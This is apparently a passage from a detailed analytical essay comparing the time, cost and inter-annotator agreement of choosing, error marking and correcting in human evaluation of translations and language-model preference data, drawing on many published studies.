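Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, used the right design but didn't publish the times. The same three professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, and chose the better of two without marking anything. Song and colleagues estimate that choosing costs about one-third less than marking translations one at a time, so marking costs about 50 per cent more than choosing. Their annotators also recorded a category and a severity for each error, which takes time, much as ticking reasons did in CH-Wang and colleagues' study.

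Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, timed professional translators who marked errors in Japanese translations and scored them, with one to four translations on screen. The study had no condition in which people only chose between translations. Marking took 77.8 seconds per translated paragraph with one translation on screen, 55.4 with two and 53.7 with three. The time fell partly because annotators marked fewer errors. With two translations on screen, they marked an average of 1.3 errors per paragraph, down from 1.9 with one, and the time per error hardly changed (42.2 seconds, compared with 40.5). With three, the time per error fell to 35.3 seconds.

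Across all their conditions, Zouhar and colleagues measured between 35 and 54 seconds per marked error, including reading time. CH-Wang and colleagues report 455 seconds for choosing with marks, or 44 seconds per highlight. The tasks differ a lot, but that total looks ordinary in comparison. The 419 seconds they report for a plain choice is more puzzling.

A preference judgment can be much quicker than that. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people each judged 100 conversations for harmlessness and 100 for helpfulness, taking an average of 56 or 57 seconds per judgment, excluding long pauses. The same people then explained their reasoning aloud, which took another 309 seconds per conversation for harmlessness and 275 for helpfulness. Explaining reasons aloud takes much longer than highlighting, so these times are an upper extreme, but reasons can still be slow to record even when people already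 have them in mind. The percentage increase in time also depends on the baseline, since 36 extra seconds would add 9 per cent to a 419-second choice but 63 per cent to a 57-second one.

Marking errors may also improve the choice between responses. Song and colleagues measured how often annotators agreed on which of two translations was better. When annotators marked errors, the error scores determined the winner. For English–German, alpha was 0.24 when annotators chose without marking errors and 0.36 when they marked both translations side by side. For Chinese–English, the difference was negligible (0.24 and 0.25). In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, four annotators reached a kappa of 0.47 on 100 shared items, but they had marked the responses first, so this figure doesn't measure agreement on choices made without marking. Their agreement on the exact spans and reasons was negligible,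 which the researchers attributed mainly to annotators noticing different faults rather than disagreeing about them.

### What models learned from the marks

CH-Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on several kinds of preference pair built from these annotations. In the "plain choices" condition, each pair was the winner and loser of a comparison. The other pairs came from the model's own rewrites of disliked spans. "First edits" used only the first repair in each response. "Full rewrites" paired the original response with the version that had every repair. "Stepwise edits" used all 1,303 pairs of consecutive versions, and a downsampled version used 277 of them, the same number as in the other conditions. As another baseline, "fine-tuning", they trained the model to imitate the fully repaired responses.

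The researchers rated the models using Elo, a chess rating system in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of games. Four people made 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, and a GPT-4-based judge made 2,898 on 138 prompts. The 95 per cent intervals below are for the gap between each model's score and the highest score.

| Training data | Human Elo | Gap to best | Automatic Elo | Gap to best |
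|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 | −314 to −223 |
| Fine-tuning | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 | −313 to −234 |
| Plain choices | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 | −291 to −207 |
| First edits | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 | −232 to −147 |
| Full rewrites | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 | −57 to +31 |
| Stepwise, downsampled | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 | −76 to +28 |
| Stepwise edits | 1634 | best | 1629 | best |

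With human judges, the model trained on stepwise edits led the one trained on plain choices by 169 points, which corresponds to winning about 73 per cent of the time. The interval is wide, with a lower end of only 4 points, as might be expected from 263 comparisons spread over 21 pairs of models, or about 12 per pair. The lead was larger with the automatic judge, and its interval was well above zero. The model trained on stepwise edits was therefore probably better, but it is uncertain by how much.

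It is less clear that the human marks made it better. Plain choices compare two responses that the model produced, while the other conditions also have the model revise its responses with the source document available. The researchers did not test a condition in which the model revised its responses with no marks, or with marks in random places, so they could not separate the effect of the marks from the effect of the revision. They also list feedback from a language model instead of people as something still to try. A control with no marks or random marks would be useful because random marks also improved the system in the translation experiment.

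The training recipes also differed. The researchers tried four loss functions on each kind of data and kept the one that did best in validation. DPO did best on the plain choices. APO-down, a related method suited to pairs that differ only slightly, did best on all the edits. DPO on stepwise edits could make training collapse. The models trained on edits started from the fine-tuned model, while the one trained on plain choices started from the original. The starting point probably mattered little, because fine-tuning alone did not raise the score.

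No person wrote or approved the rewrites, so the training pairs contain whatever Llama produced as a repair. In one example, the model's analysis of a nacho restaurant review mentioned that the reviewer wanted more toppings. The edited version adds that each chip should be well covered and that a poor ratio of toppings to chips makes the dish feel incomplete. An annotator who wanted more depth might accept this addition, but another might call it padding. If training on many such edits made responses longer, some of the Elo gain could come from a preference for longer responses.

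### Nine times faster per pair

CH-Wang and colleagues also claim that their method produces preference pairs more than nine times faster. A plain choice between two responses takes 419 seconds and yields one pair, while the full task takes 455 seconds and yields 10.4 pairs, or one every 44 seconds. Those 10.4 pairs are the choice itself plus 4.7 rewritten pairs from each response.

They caution against just counting pairs, since some kinds may be less useful for training than others and their method did not train on the choice. Cutting the stepwise edits from 1,303 pairs to 277 lowered the human Elo score by only 14 points, well within the noise, so the ninefold gain in the speed of producing pairs overstates the gain in useful training data. The pairs from one response also overlap heavily, because each differs from the next by a single repair. A developer who collects only choices could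 get more pairs in the same way, by asking a model to revise each losing response.

They also cite a rise in Elo score from 1612 to 1634 for only 9 per cent more annotation time. But 1612 is the score for full rewrites, which need the same marks as the stepwise edits and so take the same annotation time. The model trained on plain choices scored 1465, so the relevant gain is 169 points rather than 22, though it includes the effect of the model's revisions and the different training recipes.

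The downsampled result may be more useful for reducing annotation time. It averages one training pair per response, and CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that marking a single span in each response could work well. At 7 to 10 seconds per highlight, one mark on each of two responses would add 15 to 20 seconds to a comparison, or about 5 per cent of 419 seconds, without the list of reasons. They did not test this directly. Their annotators marked everything they wanted to, and the model had all of those marks and reasons when it wrote the edits. It is not known whether the model would do as well with only one mark per response. They also leave open whether annotators need to see a second response at all.

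## What makes one annotation take longer than another

In the study of ten translators, which used single sentences, correcting took five times as long as marking. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, which used pairs of long responses, marking added 9 per cent to the time taken to choose between them. The difference in text length can produce very different ratios even if a mark takes the same time in both studies.

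### Reading, deciding and acting

A simple model splits annotation time into three parts:

$$T = aW + D + cN$$

Here $W$ is the number of words the annotator reads and $a$ the seconds per word, $D$ is the time spent deciding, $N$ is the number of marks or changes, and $c$ is the time each one takes. Suppose people read four words a second, need 5 seconds to mark a fault and 15 to correct one, and decide in 5 seconds about a 20-word sentence and in 30 seconds about two 400-word responses. An annotator who finds two faults then needs these times:

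| Task | 20-word sentence | Two 400-word responses |
|---|---|---|
| Read and decide | 10 s | 230 s |
| Read, decide and mark two faults | 20 s | 240 s |
| Read, decide and correct two faults | 40 s | 260 s |

The two marks take 10 seconds in both columns. They double the time for the sentence but add only 4 per cent to the time for the responses.

This assumes that the responses have only two faults. If they had as many faults per word as the sentence does, the annotator would make 80 marks, which would take 400 of the 630 seconds. Marking therefore takes a small share of the time on long texts only when annotators mark few things in them. The model also treats the three parts as independent, although someone who has already marked the faults may decide faster.

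Multiplying the two published ratios (5 × 1.09, or about 5.4) doesn't reliably estimate how much longer correcting takes than choosing, because the difference between correcting and marking shrinks when reading takes up most of the time. In the table, correcting the sentence, a task with little to read, takes twice as long as marking it, and marking the responses takes 1.04 times as long as choosing between them. The product of these ratios is about 2.1, but correcting the responses takes only 1.13 times as long as choosing between them.

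Differences in seconds carry over between studies better than ratios do, but only if the marks or changes are of similar size. Marks were usually a word or two long in the translation study but averaged 79 words in CH-Wang and colleagues' study.

### Error marking in translation evaluation

Researchers who rank translation systems have timed error marking more often than anyone else. In their most detailed protocol, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators mark each error and give it a category and a severity. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), they mark errors and severity but not category, then give an overall score from 0 to 100. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared the two protocols on English–German translations by 12 systems and a human translator.

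Kocmi and colleagues found that the median time per paragraph across all annotations was 38 seconds for MQM and 29 for ESA. Averaging each annotator's median instead gave 49 seconds for MQM and 34 for ESA. ESA therefore took about a quarter to a third less time, which they attribute mainly to its simpler marking.

The categories probably don't account for all of that. ESA annotators marked an average of 0.45 errors per segment, so at least 55 per cent of the segments had no marks. The MQM annotators averaged 0.53, so many of their segments had none either. The segment with the median time may well have had no errors to categorize. The MQM annotators might have read more slowly because they had more kinds of error in mind, or they might just have been slower workers. They were ten professionals experienced in the protocol, while the ESA annotators were bilingual speakers and translators.

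The number of marks varied even more between groups of annotators. A second ESA group, hired through a different agency, marked 1.00 errors per segment, more than twice as many as the first. Annotators in an earlier MQM campaign on the same translations had marked 3.37, about six times as many as the new MQM group. In the model, $N$ therefore depends on the annotator as well as the text. With practice, annotators in both protocols also became nearly 0.2 seconds faster with each segment, which adds up to 17 to 20 seconds over 100 segments.

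Zouhar and colleagues' study of contrastive ESA allows a numerical test of the model, because annotators who see several translations of one text need to read the source only once. The test treats the time per translation as the sum of a shared reading time divided by the number of translations on screen, a fixed time, and a time for each marked error. Solving for these three times with the measurements for one, two and three translations gives about 27 seconds of shared reading, 23 seconds per translation and 14 seconds per error. For four translations with 1.6 errors each, these values predict 53 seconds per translation, compared with a measured 59.3.

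That is a reasonable fit for so crude a model, and the missing 6 seconds may come from the effort of keeping four translations in mind. But the published error counts are rounded to one decimal place, so the time per error could be anywhere from about 11 to 22 seconds. The times are also less regular when split by type of text. For news, the time per translation fell from 81 seconds with one on screen to 43 with three. For social media posts, it went from 55 to 39 and back up to 56.

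Such values carry over poorly to other annotators. A smaller campaign in the same study used the same protocol, with one translation on screen, and drew on the same set of source texts, but its annotators took 167.3 seconds per paragraph instead of 77.8. They marked 3.5 errors instead of 1.9, but even at 22 seconds each, the extra errors account for only about 35 of the 90 extra seconds. Zouhar and colleagues attribute the difference in time, which is much larger than the one between ESA and MQM, to the annotators and the selection of translation systems.

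### Ranking two translations side by side

Song and colleagues estimate that ranking translations takes about one-third less time than marking errors in them, but part of that saving may come from the layout. An annotator who marks two translations separately reads the source twice and each translation once. An annotator who ranks them side by side needs to read the source only once, which cuts the reading by a quarter if all the texts are equally long. Marking errors side by side would cut the reading by the same amount, so the difference in time between marking and ranking may be smaller than the estimate suggests.

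Ranking also produces more ties, which are useless as preference pairs. For Chinese–English, 19 per cent of pairs tied with ranking and 7 per cent with MQM scores. If marking errors in a pair costs $1.00 and ranking it costs $0.67, each pair with a winner costs $1.08 with marking and $0.82 with ranking, so the saving falls from a third to about a quarter. But some of the MQM winners may be spurious, because an annotator who sees one translation at a time can mark an error in one and overlook the same error in the other.

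### Marks suggested by a machine

A program that finds likely errors first should help if annotators spend much of their time looking for them. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan tested this with ESA in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024). A program based on GPT-4 marked likely errors, and professional translators deleted, moved or added marks before giving their own score. The program tended to mark too many errors rather than too few, because deleting a wrong mark is faster than searching a whole text for a missing one.

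With the program's suggestions, the time per marked span fell from 71 to 31 seconds, but the time per segment fell only from 58 to 52 seconds. Segments averaged 1.63 marked spans with suggestions and 0.45 without, and the program itself had supplied 1.51 spans per segment. Much of the drop in time per span therefore comes from dividing a similar amount of time by more spans, most of which the program had found.

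One of the reported times per span also doesn't match the span counts. With suggestions, 52 seconds per segment divided by 1.63 spans is 32 seconds per span, close to the reported 31. Without suggestions, 58 seconds divided by 0.45 spans is 129 seconds, but the reported figure is 71. The researchers may have calculated the average differently, for example by first finding each annotator's time per span. If 129 is the better figure, annotators marked each span about four times as fast with suggestions, rather than about twice as fast, but they still saved only 6 seconds per segment.

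The 58-second figure is also puzzling, because Kocmi and colleagues report medians of 29 and 34 seconds for ESA. The two papers give the same span counts and average score, so they probably describe the same annotations. The 58 seconds is probably a mean, which a few long breaks can raise, so the choice of average can double a reported time.

The small saving per segment fits the model, since suggestions reduce searching and clicking but not reading. In the same study, ESA time had a correlation of 0.19 with the number of words in the translation and 0.04 with the number of marked spans. Both correlations are weak, and length explains about 4 per cent of the variation in time, so the model is of little use for predicting the time for a single segment.

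*MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) also measured modest savings. Annotators who started from automatic marks took 12 per cent less time for Chinese–English than those who started from nothing, and 2 per cent less for English–German. The gain was larger in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023), where annotators analyzed the grammar of sentences. Starting from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long as correcting a parser's output. A parser can save an action on almost every word because grammatical analysis labels almost every word, while error marking leaves most words unlabeled.

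Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan found that skipping some segments altogether would save more. The program found no errors in 24 per cent of segments, and the annotators added none in nearly nine-tenths of those. Giving all of that 24 per cent full marks without human review would have saved almost a quarter of the budget and changed the order of only one pair of translation systems.

### Do suggestions steer annotators?

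Suggestions also raised agreement between annotators. The correlation between two annotators' direct scores rose from 0.376 to 0.533, and the correlation between scores calculated from their marks rose from 0.327 to 0.671. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge that the shared suggestions caused the second increase.

Annotators can reach this kind of agreement without using any judgment. When the program suggested a single error in a segment, annotators deleted it 28 per cent of the time. Two people who each deleted 28 per cent of such suggestions at random would still agree on about 60 per cent of them.

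The annotators did not simply accept what they saw. To test this, the researchers replaced parts of some translations with nonsense and left it unmarked. Annotators marked the nonsense in 71 per cent of cases when they had suggestions elsewhere in the text, and in 56 per cent when they had none. They also edited the suggestions as much at the end of the task as at the beginning.

But the program's suggestions do seem to have influenced the overall ranking. The program ran on GPT-4, and both it and the annotators who used it ranked GPT-4 as the best translation system. In the earlier MQM campaign, annotators had ranked the human translation first. Zouhar and colleagues warn against evaluating a system with suggestions from the same underlying model.

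The grammar study is a cleaner test because its researchers could check annotations against a reference analysis. Annotators who started from the parser's output agreed with each other more but were no more accurate. So if suggestions raise agreement in error marking, the marks may still not be more accurate.

### How long corrections take

*Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021) timed 15 professionals as they corrected English–Czech translations to a publishable standard. The professionals took an average of 5.66 seconds per word, or nearly two minutes for a 20-word sentence. In the study of ten translators, correcting took about 3 seconds per word, but those translators were mostly students and could not use dictionaries.

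About 1.1 of the 5.66 seconds passed before the first edit. The researchers capped this thinking time at 10 seconds per word because some editors had clearly taken breaks (the longest recorded time for one word was almost 25 minutes). The remaining four-fifths includes typing, rereading and deciding on later changes, so the parts of the model are hard to separate in a correction. Editors spent 3.17 seconds per word even on a human translation mixed in with the machine ones.

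Average editing time ranged from 4.10 to 8.25 seconds per word across the 13 translation systems. The fastest and slowest to edit were versions of the same system, saved at nearby points in its training. Their output was of similar quality by automatic measures, and editors changed it by about the same amount. Different editors worked on the two versions, which is the most likely reason one took twice as long. Translating from scratch took 6.00 seconds per word, faster than correcting the output of several systems.

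*Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (Ahsan, Mujadia and Sharma, 2021) measured differences between editors more directly. Professional translators alternated between correcting machine translations of news and translating from scratch. They averaged 979 words an hour (3.7 seconds per word) when correcting and 359 words an hour when translating. One translator was 7 per cent slower when correcting than when translating, and another was 411 per cent faster.

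Much of this spread reflects how many sentences the translators left unchanged. The five who accepted 16 to 25 per cent of the sentences unchanged all gained at least 169 per cent in speed, while the four who accepted 3 per cent or fewer gained at most 105 per cent. The researchers had already excluded a tenth translator, who accepted 68 per cent unchanged. Raters saw no clear difference in quality between the corrected and the fresh translations overall, so the faster translators may have been right to change less, although this overall result doesn't show whether each of them was.

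The amount of typing varied less between studies than the time did. Ahsan and colleagues counted 0.54 keystrokes per source character when translators made corrections, close to the 0.6 clicks and keystrokes that Kreutzer and colleagues recorded. Only 46 per cent of these keystrokes entered new text. The rest moved the cursor or deleted text, so changing one word in the middle of a sentence takes more keystrokes than typing the new word.

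A single value of $c$ is also a simplification because some errors take longer to fix than others. *Time Is Effort* (2025), a paper on how long people take to correct the output of grammar tools, cites translation studies that estimate a separate time for each type of error.

Marking errors in advance might shorten an editor's search for them. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested highlighted errors with 42 professional post-editors. Whether the highlights helped depended on the subject area, the language and the editor's speed, and highlights made by people differed only modestly from automatic ones. A developer who pays one person to mark errors and another to correct them therefore can't assume that faster corrections will cover the cost of the marking.

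### Cost per item, per mark and per usable pair

Pay can affect the cost of an annotation more than time does. Kocmi and colleagues paid their MQM experts twice the hourly wage of the ESA annotators. The median time per segment averaged 49 seconds for MQM and 34 seconds for ESA, so an MQM segment took 1.4 times as long and cost about 2.9 times as much.

Few of these studies report how much they paid. Wu and colleagues paid crowd workers $16.50 an hour in 2023. The study of ten translators paid each a flat fee of 100 euros, which came to between 22 and 50 euros an hour depending on their speed. Most of the others state only that they paid standard professional rates. These two amounts are too old, and from tasks too different, to serve as current prices for crowd workers and translators, and neither covers specialists such as doctors or lawyers.

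A price is also hard to interpret without knowing what work it covers. The table below applies an assumed wage of $18 an hour, or half a cent per second, to the times reported by CH-Wang and colleagues. Their annotators made about 10.4 highlights per pair of responses, and 9.4 of these were disliked spans that the model rewrote.

| Unit | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choice between two responses | 419 s | $2.10 |
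| Choice with marks | 455 s | $2.28 |
| One mark, as a share of the whole task | 44 s | $0.22 |
| One mark, counting only the extra time | 3.5 s | $0.02 |
| One rewritten pair, unchecked | 48 s | $0.24 |
| One rewritten pair, checked, if half are usable | 177 s | $0.88 |

The higher of the two prices for a mark is more than ten times the lower. The lower price applies only if the developer would have paid for the choice anyway.

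The last row assumes that someone reads each repaired passage before and after the change. For 79-word passages, that takes about 40 seconds per repair, or 376 seconds for all 9.4. The total of 831 seconds yields 4.7 usable pairs. Checking and discarding raise the price of a rewritten pair from $0.24 to $0.88, which is still less than half the price of a plain choice. If marking and checking required experts at twice the wage while ordinary annotators could still make the plain choices, most of that advantage would disappear, because a rewritten pair would cost $1.77 and a plain choice would still cost $2.10.

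Marks from crowd workers can be poor enough to justify discarding half of them. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), workers marked errors in short summaries of longer descriptions, at a total cost of nearly £800 including pilots. Only 24 per cent of the workers passed the attention checks. Experts examined a sample of the marks and found that slightly more than half pointed to no error. At that rate, each genuine mark costs more than twice as much as the average mark.

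### Timing all three tasks on the same texts

No published study seems to have timed choosing, marking and correcting separately on the same items. Wu and colleagues came closest, but they reported one combined time for marking and rewriting.

Estimates of how long it would take to correct a pair of responses like those in CH-Wang and colleagues' study therefore range from 9 to 78 minutes, depending on which figures are used. Multiplying the study's 455 seconds by the fivefold ratio from translation gives 38 minutes. Starting with the 419 seconds for a choice and adding 12 seconds for each of ten changed words, the rate from the same translation study, gives 9 minutes, but this assumes that each fault needs only one new word. The highlights cover up to 830 words per pair, and correcting that many words at the Czech editors' pace would take 78 minutes.

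## What agreement figures measure, and the error rate they imply

The times and prices above don't account for how often the labels are right. Few texts come with a correct answer to check labels against, so researchers usually measure how often annotators agree. But agreement can mean that two people chose the same response, marked the same words, marked the same amount of text or gave the same verdict on each sentence. The same two annotators can score very differently on these four measures.

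### Four scores for one pair of annotators

Suppose Ana and Ben mark the errors in the 60-word leap-year answer and then compare it with the shorter response. Ana marks "five" and "one too". Ben marks "every five years" and overlooks the mistake about 1900. Both prefer the shorter response.

| Question | Ana | Ben | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which response is better? | The shorter | The shorter | 100% |
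| How much is wrong? | 3 of 60 words | 3 of 60 words | 100% |
| Which of the three sentences have errors? | Second and third | Second | 67% |
| Which words are wrong? | "five", "one", "too" | "every", "five", "years" | 33% |

The 33 per cent is an F1 score, which is twice the number of words Ana and Ben both marked, divided by the sum of their separate totals (2/6). It leaves out the words neither marked. If those words are included, the two agree on 56 of 60 words, or 93 per cent, and correcting for chance gives a kappa of 0.30.

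Figures from the earlier studies belong in different rows of this table. The ten translators' alphas measure agreement on the amount marked, Wu and colleagues' percentages measure agreement on verdicts about sentences or parts of sentences, and CH-Wang and colleagues' kappa of 0.47 measures agreement on choices. The difference between that 0.47 and the translators' 0.201 for marking therefore doesn't show that choosing is more reliable than marking.

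Agreement also depends on the question, even when the annotators stay the same. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of language models' emotional intelligence, three annotators judged the same conversations in several ways. Kappa for the three pairs of annotators ranged from −0.02 to 0.23 when they chose the better of two responses, and from 0.38 to 0.51 when they assigned a separate label with two options.

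### Omission and conflict

Ben did not mark "one too", but he would probably accept Ana's mark if he saw it, so this is an omission. If Ana had marked "Century years are special" as padding and Ben thought the phrase useful, that would be a conflict. An agreement score treats both cases alike, although a developer can repair omissions by pooling two people's marks but can settle conflicts only by choosing one person's judgment over the other's.

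*MQM Re-Annotation* gives the best evidence on how common each is. Three professional translators marked errors in each document in a set of translated news. One of the three, picked at random, later reviewed their own marks, and the other two reviewed each other's. None of them knew whose marks they were reviewing. The table gives the results as percentages of the earlier marks.

| | Chinese–English, own marks | Chinese–English, another's | English–German, own marks | English–German, another's |
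|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 81.3 | 61.9 | 83.4 | 67.3 |
| Changed | 7.8 | 12.8 | 6.4 | 11.7 |
| Deleted | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.2 | 20.9 |
| New marks added | 30.1 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 54.6 |

Translators deleted between a fifth and a quarter of another person's marks. They also deleted about a tenth of their own, so not all of those deletions reflect a lasting difference of opinion.

Reviewers may have kept some marks they disagreed with out of deference. To test for this, the researchers added false error marks to one document per language pair, on words that none of the three translators had marked. Reviewers deleted 82 per cent of these for Chinese–English and 71 per cent for English–German, though one reviewer left 79 per cent untouched. If reviewers deleted the real marks they disagreed with at the same rates, they disagreed with about 30 per cent of another person's marks in both language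 pairs (25.3/0.823 and 20.9/0.708). The true share could be higher, because a debatable mark is easier to accept than one placed at random.

So translators accept about 70 per cent of each other's marks, but their first-pass marks had a character F1 of only 0.31 to 0.35. This is the score used for Ana and Ben, counted in characters, with half credit where two people mark the same characters but disagree on severity. The two measures use different units, but a gap this wide suggests that more of the disagreement comes from translators missing errors than from disputing each other's marks.

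A second look improved agreement between translators. The researchers compared translators who had not seen each other's marks, so copying can't explain the gains below. Ranking agreement is how often two sets of marks lead to the same verdict on whether one translation is better than, worse than or equal to another.

| | First pass | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Character F1, Chinese–English | 0.31–0.32 | 0.36–0.37 |
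| Character F1, English–German | 0.32–0.35 | 0.38–0.39 |
| Ranking agreement, Chinese–English | 0.53–0.54 | 0.57 |
| Ranking agreement, English–German | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |

These gains are modest for a second round of paid work, and F1 stays below 0.4. People seem to accept many marks that they would not have made themselves, even on a second reading. Judging by what translators added to and deleted from their own work, the first pass had also missed between a quarter and a third of the errors they eventually marked. The researchers consider finding missed errors the main benefit of the review. However, some translators may have added marks because they felt a review should produce changes, and without a list of the true errors nobody can tell how many of the additions were correct.

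### How often people make the same choice

Missed faults affect choices too, although the record of a choice doesn't show them. Two people who notice different faults may pick different responses, then change their minds when they compare notes. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) used people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers themselves agreed on about 65 per cent of the hardest comparisons and 80 per cent of the easiest, but on about 95 per cent of those they had discussed. Politeness may explain some of that rise, but most of their disagreements evidently didn't come from fixed differences of taste.

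Their paid labelers, who worked alone, agreed with each other 72 per cent of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) reports almost the same rate, 72.6 per cent, for a much wider range of tasks. A second group of labelers, who had not taken the screening test, agreed more often (77.3 per cent), so the screening does not seem to have improved agreement.

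Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reported agreement of only about 63 per cent, but for a different comparison, between crowdworkers and researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They had largely let the crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant and had not selected them for agreement, whereas Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers on examples with feedback and dismissed the weakest. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the roughly 320 comparisons in their check were harder than usual.

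If the left-hand and right-hand responses win equally often, 72 per cent agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.44, 77.3 per cent to 0.55 and 63 per cent to 0.26. CH-Wang and colleagues' figure of 0.47 corresponds to 73.5 per cent agreement, so their annotators in 2025 agreed about as often as labelers did in 2020.

Results from 2026 vary more. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 for 400 pairs of responses in dementia-care conversations. In *SHARD* (2026), crowdworkers judged which of two responses was more helpful, or called a tie, with a kappa of 0.48 on 50 prompts. The three annotators in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) compared pairs on four fixed criteria and agreed more, with kappas between 0.67 and 0.77 and identical labels on 70 of 100 items. Agreement in AttuneBench, where people judged emotional support,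 was at the low end. Asking a narrow question with stated criteria seems to affect agreement more than the year or the annotators' pay.

Agreement also depends on which pairs are compared. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found two comparisons in Stiennon and colleagues' data with judgements from 22 people each. One split 11 to 11 and the other 22 to 0. They argue that agreement largely reflects the difference in quality between the two texts, so a developer can raise it by choosing easier pairs. It may also fall as models improve and both responses become good. Bai and colleagues saw a sign of this in a model trained to predict people's choices, which was right for 74 per cent of pairs from their earliest assistant but only 67 per cent from the latest versions.

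### Agreement after filtering

The highest recent figure is a weighted kappa of 0.890, for the 40,476 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). Weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements about preference strength more than small ones, so it isn't directly comparable with the plain kappas above. The weighting alone doesn't explain so high a figure, because *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports weighted kappas of only 0.268 for the MultiPref dataset and 0.389 for preferences inferred from the ratings in an earlier HelpSteer dataset.

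Filtering annotations can also raise kappa, as two earlier papers in the HelpSteer series show. *HelpSteer2* (2024) had up to five annotators rate each response, kept the three who agreed most, and removed annotators who often disagreed with the others. Kappa for helpfulness then rose from 0.465 to 0.706. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), keeping the three most similar choices and discarding pairs with a wide spread brought kappa to 0.843, and dropping ties brought it to 0.878.

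Keeping only the most similar labels can produce perfect agreement even from random choices. If five annotators each choose between two responses by tossing a coin, at least three must make the same choice, so the three most similar labels for every pair always match. A scale with more steps weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. Filtering may still produce better training data, since it removes careless work, but kappa after filtering no longer predicts how often a new annotator would agree with the label.

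### Ratings compared with choices

Researchers often prefer choices to ratings because comparing two things seems easier than scoring one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gives a more practical reason. The team first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, which can carry more information per label, but found it hard to tell how well the labelers were doing.

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) compared rating with pairwise comparison on 800 English translations of sentences from German TED talks. Sixteen students rated single translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen chose the better of two or stated no preference. The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha.

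| | Ratings | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Between annotators, all data | 0.231 | 0.239 |
| After standardizing each person's ratings | 0.282 | – |
| Most consistent annotators only | 0.506 | 0.391 |
| Least disputed translations only | 0.324 | 0.352 |
| Same annotator twice, all data | 0.401 | 0.509 |

Standardizing gives each rater's ratings the same average and spread, which removes the effect of a rater's habit of scoring high or low. The filtered ratings in the third and fourth rows are standardized.

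*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) later summarized these results and concluded that ratings were more reliable than choices, citing the filtered figures of 0.51 and 0.39. Those figures cover only the 8 most consistent of 16 raters and the 5 most consistent of 14 choosers, selected with different cut-offs. With all the data, the two methods did equally well, and filtering out disputed translations instead of annotators put choices slightly ahead. Individuals also repeated their own choices more reliably than their own ratings, though the difference was not significant.

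Song and colleagues' translators agreed barely more when choosing between two translations than when marking errors in one translation at a time. Choosing gave an alpha of 0.24 in both language pairs, while marking gave 0.218 for Chinese–English and 0.235 for English–German. The only large gain came from marking errors in two translations side by side, and only in English–German. The translators had done the single marking in 2023 and the rest in 2024, so practice may have contributed to the gains.

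Song and colleagues found that showing translations together had a much clearer effect on each annotator's consistency. When two Chinese–English translations contained the same error, annotators marked it in both 27 per cent of the time if they saw the translations separately and 67.5 per cent of the time if they saw them together. For English–German, the rate rose from 45 to 79 per cent.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because each method has its own source of noise. Ratings depend on each rater's personal scale, though standardizing the ratings can largely correct for this. Choosing between two texts avoids that problem, but when the texts are about equally good, a minor impression can decide the choice. The students in the 2018 study complained of this, especially when both translations were similar or similarly bad. Side-by-side marking is the slowest of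 these methods, but it reduces both problems because one person judges both texts by the same standard and the marks produce a graded score.

Two reliable methods can still measure different things. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites work by Bansal and colleagues in which preferences inferred from ratings differed significantly from those inferred from rankings, for both human and AI annotators.

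### From kappa to an error rate

Suppose that every comparison has one right answer, that the left-hand and right-hand responses are right equally often, and that annotators make mistakes independently and at the same rate. Kappa then converts to an error rate. If each annotator is right with probability $a$, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$p_o = a^2 + (1-a)^2.$$

Chance agreement is 0.5, so

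$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - 0.5}{0.5} = 4a^2 - 4a + 1 = (2a-1)^2,$$

and for annotators who do better than guessing,

$$a = \frac{1+\sqrt{\kappa}}{2}.$$

A kappa of 0.47 implies that a single label is right about 84 per cent of the time. The 16 per cent error rate is lower than the 26.5 per cent of pairs on which two annotators disagree, because a mistake by either annotator alone causes a disagreement.

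Taking the majority of three labels gives the right answer when at least two are right, which has probability $a^3 + 3a^2(1-a)$.

| Kappa | Two people agree | One label right | Majority of three right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 60% | 72% | 81% |
| 0.47 | 73.5% | 84% | 93% |
| 0.70 | 85% | 92% | 98% |

At a kappa of 0.47, taking the majority of three labels cuts the error rate from 16 to 7 per cent but triples the cost. A developer can get the same result for less by asking a third person only when the first two disagree. That takes 2.27 labels per pair on average, which costs $4.76 instead of $6.30 at the earlier estimate of $2.10 per label.

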